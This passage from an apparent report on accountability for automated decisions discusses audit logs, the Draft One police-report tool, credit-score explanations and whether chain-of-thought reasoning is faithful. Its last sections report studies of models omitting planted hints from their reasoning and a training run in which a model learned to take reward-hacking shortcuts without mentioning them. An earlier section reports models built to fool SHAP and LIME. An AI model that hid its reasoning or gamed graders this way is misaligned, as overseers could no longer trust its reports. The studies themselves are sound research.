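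*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) covers the engineering in more detail. Its example is a bank whose chat assistant answers mortgage questions. A customer follows the assistant's advice, and the bank's underwriters later tell him that the recommended mortgage does not suit his income and risk. The bank has to find out which model version was live, which prompt templates and settings it ran with, who approved it, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. In many companies, that information is scattered across engineers' tracking tools, configuration files and email threads.

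In this design, software adds an entry to a shared record whenever something changes, such as the end of a training run or a new prompt template. A manager who approves a release, or waives one of the usual checks, must also enter a name, a reason and the limits of the permission in the record. All entries use common identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment, so an auditor can find every entry related to the mortgage assistant in the week of the complaint and put them in order. Companies that will not share their raw records can publish signed references to them, with a few harmless details, so that an auditor can at least follow the chain from one company to the next.

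This design records approvals well, which engineers' tools usually leave out, but it records individual conversations less well. The small open-source library that Ojewale and colleagues built to demonstrate the idea saves a hash of each question and answer (a short code computed from the text) and at most a brief preview. The customer would therefore learn from it that a conversation took place and which version produced it, but not what the assistant told him, unless the bank had kept the text elsewhere. Ojewale and colleagues also accept that their trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. They leave it to future research to study how auditors would use such a record and whether having one changes anybody's behavior.

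### Draft One

The designers Citron described left out the audit trail. Axon, the largest American supplier of police body cameras, sold a product that created the most important record and then discarded it.

Axon's Draft One uses a version of ChatGPT to write police reports from the audio, but not the video, recorded by an officer's body camera. It leaves bracketed gaps where the officer should add detail. The officer is supposed to correct the text, then sign a statement that the report came from Draft One and that he or she has reviewed it. The officer then pastes the text into the department's records system and closes the window. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, investigated the product in July 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One did not keep the original draft after the officer closed the window, and saved no later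 versions.

Police reports influence whether prosecutors bring charges and whether judges keep a suspect in jail before trial, so it matters who wrote which sentence. A person who mutters "yeah" through a conversation may only mean that he is listening, but a program might record it as agreement. *SB 524* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the California law discussed below, describes a similar mistake in medicine, where a program that wrote up doctors' notes described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user because the patient had mentioned pine needles in the yard. If an officer overlooks a mistake like that in a police report and the program's draft wasn't saved, nobody can later tell whether the program or the officer introduced it. EFF added in December 2025 that an officer whose testimony contradicts the report could blame the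 AI, and that this is hard to disprove without the draft.

Axon was open about the deletion, at least with its customers. At a roundtable, its senior product manager for generative AI said that the company did not store the original draft "by design", because it did not want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers and our attorney's offices". In other words, Axon did not keep the draft because a court or a defense lawyer might ask for it. The National Security Council had reacted to Iran-Contra in much the same way.

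A second Axon employee defended the practice by saying that nobody makes an officer with a word processor save every draft. Police departments never kept such drafts, and a lawyer can still check the report against what people said if the department keeps the recording. But the person who wrote those drafts was there. As EFF replied, Draft One involves two parties, so there are two documents: the one that Axon's program sent to the officer and the one that the officer sent back. Comparing them would also show whether the officer had changed anything.

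Axon pointed to Draft One's audit log as its safeguard. The log recorded that an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed a setting, but it recorded nothing about the text. EFF found no way to export a list of all the reports written with the product, and the police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce one. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 reports from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "draft one". When the police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled with a journalist's request, Axon first told them that there was no filter for such reports, then sent them the data, which it said it tracked internally.

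### California's law and what followed

California Senate Bill 524, signed on October 10, 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026, as section 13663 of the Penal Code. Every police report written wholly or partly with AI must now carry a notice that names the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that at least identifies who used the AI and which footage the report came from.

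The law defines the first draft as text that the AI produced alone, which is what Draft One had been discarding. But it requires saving much less than the table lists for the car loan. It does not mention the prompt or the model version. It also does not clearly cover an officer who dislikes the first draft, runs the program twice more and uses the third result, because it requires only "the first draft created". A lawyer can compare the draft with the final report, but cannot treat the AI's wording as the officer's statement, because the law does not count a draft as one.

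Associations of police chiefs and officers opposed the bill because of the paperwork, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. Fresno police said their system already produced disclosures and audit trails, though they may have meant only the kind of log that EFF had described. Axon said it was committed to complying. The case for the product is also uncertain, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the only randomized trial to that point had found no difference in how long officers took to write reports.

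Utah requires these reports to include a notice and the officer's certificate of accuracy, but it does not require the draft to be kept. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided not to accept narratives written with AI.

Police forces are still adopting the tools. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of users in Michigan. San Diego's police, who would have to follow the California law, asked for information about such programs in July 2026 (McWhinney, *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*, 2026).

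A case in Arizona shows what can happen when a court is told that AI helped write a police report but is told little else. In November 2026, a Maricopa County judge released a man whom a state trooper had arrested for driving under the influence. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the judge did not find probable cause for the arrest after learning that AI had helped write the report. The trooper had used Truleo, a competitor of Draft One, according to *Maricopa County Judge Tosses DUI Case After Trooper's AI-Written Report* (The Phoenix Focal, 2026). Later that month, the county's prosecutors sent police forces proposed wording for their disclosures because a court commissioner had complained that there was too little information about AI's role in this case and in a domestic violence arrest (The Phoenix Focal, *Maricopa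 County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance*, 2026).

Better wording is only a partial fix. A notice that AI wrote "part" of a report gives a judge a reason to doubt all of it. Given the first draft as well, the judge could have seen which observations the trooper had added or corrected, and might have been able to rely on those.

### Making later changes detectable

Saving the right items does not help much if the organisation can later edit them without detection. A tamper-evident log, which anyone can check for later changes, protects records better than the scattered copies of a paper file did.

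The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number of fixed length (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of an income figure gives a completely different one. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that nobody could feasibly find a second text with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. If H is the hash function and e₁, e₂, e₃ are the entries, then:

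h₁ = H(e₁, a fixed starting value)
h₂ = H(e₂, h₁)
h₃ = H(e₃, h₂)

and so on. Suppose someone at the lender changes the income in entry 500 from $3,900 to $3,150. The entry no longer matches its hash. If the employee replaces that hash as well, entry 501 no longer matches, because its hash covered the old one, and the problem runs on to the end of the log.

An employee who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating every hash from entry 500 onward, which a computer can do quickly. Deleting the last hundred entries is even easier, because the shorter chain is still consistent. The demonstration library by Ojewale and colleagues uses a simple chain and checks it by recalculating the hashes, so on its own it would miss both changes. They suggest strengthening the log with an outside time-stamping service. Some step of that kind is essential. If the lender sends its latest hash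 to a regulator every night, the regulator can detect any later change to the entries up to that point.

A chain is also clumsy for an applicant who wants to check one entry, because he needs data on every entry between his own and the hash that the regulator holds. A hash tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s, solves this. The lender hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the root. With four entries A, B, C and D, the pairs are AB and CD, and the root is the hash of those two results. To prove that C is in the tree, the lender gives the applicant the hash of D and the hash of AB. The applicant hashes C, hashes the result together with D's hash to get CD, then hashes that together with AB and checks that the result matches the published root.

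For a log of 1,048,576 entries the pairing takes 20 rounds, because 1,048,576 is 2 multiplied by itself 20 times. The proof needs one neighboring hash from each round:

20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

That is about as much data as a hundred words of plain text. A log twice as long needs only one more hash, or 672 bytes in all. The applicant sees only hashes, not anyone else's entry. But he has to be sure everyone has the same root, since a dishonest lender could keep two trees and give one root to the regulator and the other to applicants.

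None of this shows that the lender logged every decision. A decision that was never logged doesn't break any hash. The only way to find it is to compare the log with a record somebody else made, such as the bank's list of payments.

A tamper-evident log cannot show that an entry was true either. Colorado's caseworkers entered data they knew to be false, and a hash tree would have preserved it unchanged. Other cryptographic methods can prove that a program followed a stated procedure, but they also don't verify the data people enter.

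### How much to keep, and for how long

Organisations that keep less usually cite cost or privacy. Cost is a weak reason not to keep text. If the file on one loan takes 200 kilobytes, a lender that makes a million decisions a year needs 200 gigabytes of storage a year, which fits on a laptop. Recordings and scanned documents take much more space, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything would need vast storage. Searching the records is also expensive when a system produces millions of entries.

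Privacy is the more serious objection. A complete file on the car loan contains three months of a man's spending, and a complete record of a benefits office would describe the illnesses and debts of people who had little choice about handing over the information. Cobbe and colleagues point out that police and surveillance agencies may want such records too. Employers can also use the records to monitor staff, because a log of how long a loan officer looked at each case tracks the officer's work throughout the day.

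Ojewale and colleagues therefore recommend saving data about each event in preference to the text itself. Followed strictly, this advice would defeat the record's purpose for the person affected. A lender that kept only the hash of the bank statements could prove it had not swapped them, but the man could not see what the model had read.

It seems better to split the record. The lender can keep the full text in a separate store, with restricted access and a deletion date, and put only its hash in the permanent log. The log still passes every check after the text is deleted. But someone could recover a short item, such as a monthly income, by hashing every plausible figure until one matched, so the lender has to mix a long random number into each item before hashing it and delete that number along with the text. The log should also record everyone who opens the store.

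The deletion date should depend on how long the person has to object. California requires police to keep the first draft of a report for as long as the report itself, and some other laws set minimum retention periods for logs. An appeal like Eldridge's took more than a year, so a supplier that overwrites its logs every 30 days would have destroyed the evidence long before the appeal was decided.

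## Reasons, causes and explanations of a scored decision

A lender that kept every item in the car-loan table could reconstruct its refusal exactly, but the man could still fairly ask why it had turned him down. He could be asking for a reason, a cause or an explanation. A reason is a consideration that would justify the decision, such as an income too low to cover the payments. A cause is whatever actually produced the decision. An explanation is what the lender tells him.

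The reason for a decision, its cause and its explanation often coincide, but they can easily differ. Suppose a supervisor in the New York welfare office ends a mother's aid out of personal dislike, then discovers that her income was over the limit and puts that in the letter. Her income is a good reason to end the aid, and it is the explanation she receives, but it did not cause the decision. The people in the photograph experiment who praised a face they hadn't chosen similarly gave reasons that hadn't caused their choice, but they didn't know it.

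### Why courts want the reason that was used

The mother was ineligible whether or not the supervisor disliked her. When a federal agency argues that this kind of fact makes a motive like the supervisor's harmless, American courts mostly reject the argument.

In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to uphold an agency's order on a ground the agency had not used. Managers of a utility holding company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganize it. The SEC found no dishonesty, but it would approve the reorganization only if the managers surrendered those shares at cost plus 4% interest, while everyone else exchanged theirs for stock in the new company. The SEC said it was applying principles that courts had already laid down for people in positions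 of trust, but the Supreme Court found no such principle in earlier decisions. By then the SEC's lawyers had a better argument, that managers largely control the timing of a reorganization and that the commission's experience justified a strict rule. Justice Frankfurter accepted that the SEC had the power to act on grounds like these, but it had not done so.

Congress had given this judgment to the commission. If lawyers could supply the grounds afterwards, the decision could rest on a judgment that nobody with the authority to make it had made. The rule against supplying grounds afterwards applies only to agencies. As *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out, the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and an appeals court may affirm a judgment that a lower court reached for the wrong reasons.

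Justice Black, dissenting, thought the majority was merely asking the SEC for "more words". His view had some merit, because the SEC turned the managers down again and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947.

The reason also has to fit the facts. In 1981 the federal road safety agency dropped a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts, which it had once estimated could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By then, manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could permanently detach most of those belts. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court required a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made" and held that the agency had not shown one. Detachability was a reason to doubt that the belts would work, but the agency had not considered requiring airbags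 alone.

Both agencies lost because the reason they had given did not justify what they did. In the census case, *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court instead found that the evidence supported adding the citizenship question and that the secretary had weighed the risks reasonably. But it did not accept that he had acted for the only reason he gave, enforcing the Voting Rights Act. The secretary's policy director did not know why the secretary wanted the question, but considered it his job to "find the best rationale", and first approached two offices that had nothing to do with voting rights. The Court added that officials often have political motives they don't mention, and that this alone does not invalidate a decision.

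Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason, and he predicted endless litigation about motives. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reported that five days after the ruling, the Justice Department announced that the 2020 form would not include the question.

Shapiro and Murphy (2016), in *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable*, argue that accepting only the reasons an agency gave at the time leads agencies to spend years writing impenetrable justifications for new regulations, in case a judge later finds a gap, and leads courts to throw out sensible regulations over flaws an agency could easily repair. They would let agencies rely on later justifications that use only information the public could examine while the agency was writing the regulation. That seems a fair compromise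 for regulations, which outsiders can comment on before they take effect. It would not work well for decisions about one person's benefits or loan, because no outsider has examined anything before the decision.

### One applicant and two true answers

A statistical score fits awkwardly into this scheme. Take an invented one:

Score = 600 + 2 × years of credit history − 1.5 × percent of available credit used − 40 × missed payments

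The lender refuses anyone who scores below 530. To set the weights, it would take the records of past borrowers and have a program find the weights that best separate those who defaulted from those who didn't. Nobody at the lender decided that one particular woman's missed payment should count for 40 points. She might have missed it because she was in the hospital. A loan officer could have asked about that, but the formula has no input for the reason.

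Conventional scorecards have the same limitation. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) explain in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that such a scorecard deducts the same number of points for using 85% of one's credit whether the file covers fifteen years with no late payments or two years with recent ones. A score therefore has a cause that anyone can write out in full and a general reason (people with such records defaulted more often), but it involves no judgment about the applicant herself.

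Suppose she has 3 years of history, uses 60% of her credit and has missed 1 payment:

600 + (2 × 3) − (1.5 × 60) − (40 × 1) = 476

She fails by 54 points. To say which factor was to blame, the lender has to compare her with someone.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Points she loses by comparison | Applicants just above the pass mark | Points she loses by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
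| Years of history | 3 | 10 | 14 | 5 | 4 |
| Percent of credit used | 60 | 30 | 45 | 50 | 15 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.2 | 32 | 0 | 40 |
| Score | 476 | 567 | 91 | 535 | 59 |

Her biggest problem depends on whom she is compared with. It is how much credit she uses if the comparison is with the average applicant, and the missed payment if it is with people who only just passed. Both answers are true and come from the same arithmetic.

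American law lets the lender give either. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to tell people the principal reasons for a refusal, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, allows a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, a comparison with all applicants, or any other method that gives substantially similar results. In this example the choice affects only the order of the reasons, since a notice with two reasons would name the same two. The choice matters more when a model has dozens of factors because, according to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

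The same commentary requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if its connection to repaying a loan is unclear. The lender need not explain how a factor hurt the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The notice must therefore disclose something close to the cause of the decision, but it need not show that the cause was a good reason. Under *Chenery* and *State Farm*, an agency must disclose the cause and also show that it was a good reason.

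Real models produce the same kind of switch. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and used 53% of her revolving credit, and compared her with two groups without changing her record or the model. She lost the most points for the delinquency when compared with a broad group of applicants who had narrowly passed, but the most for credit use when compared with those among them whose payment histories were more like hers and who used 27% of their credit on average.

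### Models that are not simple sums

Many lenders now use gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees. In these models, the effect of one factor can depend on another, so no single weight describes it.

If the invented formula took another 30 points off anyone who has both missed a payment and used more than 50% of their credit, the woman's score would drop to 446, 89 points below that of the typical applicant just above the pass mark. Neither fact alone would have led to the extra deduction, so it is unclear which one to attribute it to.

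SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, settles this with a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the gains of a joint venture. Start from the comparison applicant and switch the facts to the woman's one at a time. If credit use changes before missed payments, it costs 15 points and the missed payment then costs 70. In the opposite order the missed payment costs 40 and credit use costs 45. Averaging over the possible orders gives:

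credit use: (15 + 45) ÷ 2 = 30
missed payment: (70 + 40) ÷ 2 = 55

Adding 4 points for her short history brings the total to 89. The shares always add up to the gap, which is a large part of the method's appeal. But nothing in the lender's program corresponds to 30 or 55. Those figures depend on Shapley's rule, which splits the extra penalty evenly, and on the choice of comparison applicant.

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, instead makes many altered copies of the woman's record, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the copies closest to her actual record the most influence. If the copies vary her credit use only between 55% and 65%, none of them crosses the 50% line, so LIME assigns the whole extra penalty to the missed payment. With a wider range, it assigns some of the penalty to credit use. Two analysts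 could therefore give her different numbers without either making a mistake.

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that groups related data into factors a customer would understand, uses Shapley's rule to compare the applicant with an approved reference profile, and lists the factors with the largest shares of the difference. The company later applied for a patent. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses the procedure as a test case for a broader problem. Researchers have many ways of measuring whether an explanation is faithful to the model, and these can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

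Two common tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model can give opposite results. If a lender refuses anyone with either a bankruptcy or an unpaid court judgment, a man with both might get a notice that names only the bankruptcy. One test keeps only the named factor and checks whether the model still refuses him. It does, so the explanation passes. The other test removes the named factor and checks whether the refusal goes away. The model still refuses him because of the court judgment, so the explanation fails. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that such tests check different claims about the model, and that whoever picks a test has to justify it by the explanation's purpose. Better measurement therefore can't settle whether the notice was faithful until someone decides what it was supposed to assert.

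A factor can also account for a large share of the score gap without being a good reason to refuse someone. A model may take off many points for heavy credit use, even if that adds little to what the lender already knows about the risk from the person's late payments and recent applications for credit. Sudjianto and Burakov measure this added information separately. If applicants who are otherwise alike default 10% of the time, and learning this applicant's credit use raises the estimate to 20%, the odds of default (the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment) rise from 10/90 to 20/80, a 2.25-fold increase. They say explicitly that this figure is not a reason to give in the notice, which has to account for the score.

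A program can also be deliberately built to produce misleading explanations. SHAP and LIME both test a model on made-up records, some of which could not describe a real person. For example, a record might change the share of a credit limit that a person has used without changing the balance or the limit. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building programs that decided by race when given a real record and by some harmless factor when given one that looked artificial. LIME then reported the harmless factor, and SHAP often did.

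The notice duty has survived a period of deregulation. Shanklin and colleagues recount that the CFPB issued guidance in 2022 saying the duty applied in full to complex algorithms, then withdrew the guidance in 2025. A 2026 rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could count as discrimination because of its results, but left the notice duty in place.

### Counterfactual explanations

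Someone refused a loan may care less about how to divide up 89 points than about what would have got her approved. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving people counterfactual explanations, each of which describes a change in the facts about a person that would have reversed the decision. A lender can give one without revealing how its model works.

Under the original formula, the woman could have reached 530 in several ways:

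- by using 24% of her credit instead of 60%
- by having 30 years of history instead of 3
- by having no missed payment and using 50% of her credit, which gives 531

If she had not missed the payment and everything else had stayed the same, she would have scored 516 and still failed. She could therefore completely correct the factor that the commentary lets the lender name as her main problem and still not get the loan. This is not a flaw in the lender's comparison, which answers a different question, but she could not tell from the notice that correcting this factor would not be enough.

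A decision usually has many counterfactuals, and the lender chooses which to mention. A lender that wanted to discourage an applicant could tell her that she would have been approved with 27 years of credit history, which she cannot acquire quickly. The lender may also have changed its model by the time she has paid down her cards. Paying them down raises her score without necessarily making her more likely to repay, since the weights only describe how repayment differed among past borrowers with different records.

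### Rudin's case for simple models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain opaque models and use models they can read instead. An explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model in every case could replace it. She also denied that simpler models are usually less accurate when the data consists of meaningful facts such as age or number of arrests. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score for predicting whether defendants will be arrested again. On data from a Florida county, a short list of rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three.

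Whatever their accuracy, the rules in this example also have the advantage that a defendant who reads them can see at once that they count his age and sex against him, and his lawyer can object.

Rudin's claim about accuracy is much weaker for photographs, sound or free text, which don't come as a short list of meaningful facts. Even with credit records, a complex model can be fairer to an individual, because it can treat heavy credit use as less worrying in a long, clean file, which an ordinary scorecard of the kind Sudjianto and Burakov describe cannot do. A readable model could include some such exceptions, but each one would make it less readable. People may also trust a model more than they should because they can follow it. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with a model's help, and those who could see its workings were worse at noticing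 when it had made a large mistake.

A simple model doesn't remove the ambiguity about reasons, either. The invented credit score is about as simple as a model can be, and it still produced two different main reasons for one refusal. With a readable formula, the woman could work out both reasons and the counterfactuals herself. On balance, Rudin seems right about benefits and credit, at least until a lender or agency shows that its complex model is materially more accurate on the decisions in question. The burden of proof should be on the institution, since only it can run the comparison.

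### An explanation without evidence

Suppose the woman has $1,200 of card debt and the lender knows of only one card, with a $2,000 limit, so it calculates that she is using 60% of her credit. She also has an unused card with a $3,000 limit, which means she is actually using 24% and should have passed. The notice gives "percent of credit used" as the main reason. That reason accurately describes the factor the lender scored, and the lender computed the percentage correctly from the data it had. She may well accept the reason, because she does owe money on a card. If she could see the 60% figure, she would know that something was wrong.

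Stewart (2026) generalizes from cases like this in *Beyond Explanation*, arguing that a person can have a complete explanation of a decision and still be unable to contest it. Contesting a decision means showing that it was wrong, which requires something to set against the institution's own account, such as the data it used, the results of comparable people, or a way to test what happens when a fact changes. An explanation provides none of these because it is the institution's account. Stewart applies this criticism to American credit notices and to European data protection law, which, he argues, yields only explanations in practice.

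The most doubtful step in the argument is the claim that an explanation gives people nothing to contest a decision with, because they often already have the evidence. If the notice had listed "missed payments" and the woman had never missed one, she would have known which bank statements to look for, and those would have been enough to start a dispute. American consumers can also obtain the credit report behind a refusal and dispute errors in it, though not the lender's own calculations. Eldridge knew from a short letter that the agency had mistaken his arthritis for a strained back. The argument is much stronger for things only the institution knows, such as the weights, the pass mark, the figure it derived from her data and how it treated other people. If the woman had disproved the missed payment, she would still have been 14 points short, and she could have learned that only from the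 formula.

Stewart also offers evidence from 168 legal disputes over algorithms between 2012 and 2025. Among the disputes that had ended, people with at least partial access to evidence won 101 of 109, and people without it won 1 of 11. For people with access, how well the institution had explained its decision made almost no difference, and the success rate was 94% both after detailed explanations and after none. The four people who had detailed explanations but no access all lost.

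These numbers are weak evidence. Stewart concedes that plaintiffs with strong cases may be the ones who obtain evidence, and that lawyers turn away clients who can't get any. One person coded all the cases, and two of the tables give different counts of the people who lost (8 or 7 with access, 10 or 12 without). The coding is also partly circular. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, and plaintiffs who can do that are more likely to win regardless of what evidence they have seen. At least one case looks misclassified. Stewart counts *Twitter v. Taamneh* as a loss after full scrutiny of the algorithm, caused by the federal law that shields online platforms. But the Supreme Court decided the case in 2023 on whether the complaint described aiding terrorism, before the plaintiffs had obtained any evidence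 from the company.

The argument doesn't depend on the figures, though. Judge Decker gave similar grounds for opening the Illinois welfare files in 1977, and the four nursing-home residents in *Feld* had a document full of reasons that they could not check. With a scored decision, the institution would have to hand over very little by comparison. Lenders can reasonably worry that publishing their weights would help competitors or applicants trying to game the score. Neither worry applies to the 60%, which describes the woman's own finances and would fit on the same line of the notice as the reason.

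## Whether a language model's written reasoning shows why it decided

The language model that read the man's bank statements for the car loan probably produced more than the figure $3,150, because many current models write out their reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. It might have written that his salary was $3,150 a month, that his other deposits varied too much to count as regular income under the lender's policy, and that the average was therefore $3,150. This text resembles the caseworker's notes in the New York folder, and the model wrote it before anyone knew of a dispute. If it accurately describes how the model reached the figure, the lender has a better record than most paper files offered, since few loan officers wrote down every step.

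### How a model produces the text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by performing billions of arithmetic operations on all the preceding text, including its own earlier sentences, so its written reasoning can affect its answer. Once a model has written that certain deposits don't count, for example, it is less likely to include them in the total. This is partly why models do better on many problems when they write out the steps.

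A model's arithmetic never appears in the text it writes, and no part of the program checks the text against the arithmetic. Training doesn't check this either. A model first learns to continue text that people wrote, including many of their explanations. Developers then usually reward it for reaching right answers, whether or not its written reasoning describes how it got there.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the calculations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku model as it added 36 and 59. The model used something like a memorized table (a number near 36 plus a number near 60) alongside more ordinary addition. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Its mistake was much like that of the people who explained why they had chosen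 a photograph they hadn't chosen.

Reasoning written before the answer can still be a rationale for a decision already made. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an experiment that measured models' internal activity and found that some had settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning.

### Testing with planted hints

Written reasoning is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that determined the answer. Barez and colleagues break this into four conditions. Changing a step should change the answer. The answer should depend on the steps and not on something else. The text should disclose every factor that mattered much, though it need not describe every calculation. The steps should also be sound by the standards of logic or law. This last condition is an odd one for a record because, as Barez and colleagues concede, a model can reason badly and report it accurately.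 If the model mistook the man's rent for a debt payment and wrote that down, the reasoning would be unsound, but the record would be useful because it would reveal the mistake.

Researchers usually can't observe directly why a model gave an answer, so they supply a possible reason themselves. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. When the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint almost certainly made the difference, so faithful reasoning should mention it.

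Miles Turpin and colleagues published an early test of this in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. The models often picked that position for the new question too, and on one set of tasks their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for wrong answers.

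Those models are long obsolete, and neither had special training in reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic tested two that did, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not evidence that written reasoning is complete.

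In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, with 498 exam questions and 41,832 runs in all. Five of the hints were words or tags added to the question, and these changed the answer 10,276 times. A sixth, which reordered the options, rarely worked. Young then had other AI models judge, in two different ways, whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | Acknowledged, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, by keyword search and then a vote of three models |
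|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, the overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not do noticeably better.

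The two columns differ most for the professor hint. The keyword search counted any mention of a professor as an acknowledgment, while Sonnet had to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A model can easily mention the professor's opinion and then present its answer as the result of its own analysis. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test against 39% in Anthropic's, which Young attributes to blunter hints, a more lenient grader and possibly a newer version of the model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) also reports that faithfulness depends on how the model is given the cue. A vendor's claim in court that its model is "90% faithful" therefore means little unless the vendor also describes the hints and the grader.

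Exam questions with planted hints are very different from benefits cases, but two of the hints have close equivalents there. If the prompt includes a caseworker's note that the mother is probably hiding income, the note works like the professor's opinion. The model may adopt the caseworker's suspicion and write reasoning that cites only her bank statements. If she asks for a second look and the office gives the same model her file with the first refusal in it, the refusal works like the "earlier conversation", which was the hint the models acknowledged least often, according to the stricter judge.

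These tests may make models' reasoning look less faithful than it is, since reasoning that omits a hint can still describe the rest of the work correctly. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning about this but still consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. Models also leave out influences on their answers when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes research by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer "yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y, and "yes" again when asked whether Y is greater than X. Something other than the two quantities must have affected at least one of those answers.

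*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) is the study closest to the decisions this report covers. It had models screen job candidates, university applicants and 2,500 invented loan applications, and looked for characteristics that shifted the outcome by a statistically significant amount. It then discarded any that the models mentioned in their reasoning. Some characteristics remained in the hiring task, so they had influenced who got an interview without appearing in the written reasons. A rejected candidate who obtained that reasoning could not have learned from it that these characteristics affected the decision.

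### A penalty that taught a model to leave things out

A developer can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less faithful. In training, models often find shortcuts that satisfy the automatic grader without doing the task, such as code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied its penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

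Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more of the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% is a fall in the frequency of words associated with shortcuts. Over the same period, the features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. If that 26% is a fair measure of the shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 at the start of training:

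start: 100 shortcuts, of which 11 unmentioned and 89 mentioned
end: 126 shortcuts, of which 46 unmentioned and 80 mentioned

The number of cases that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled. An auditor who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement even though the conduct got worse.

This was one small run, and it did not lead to a Google product. But in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

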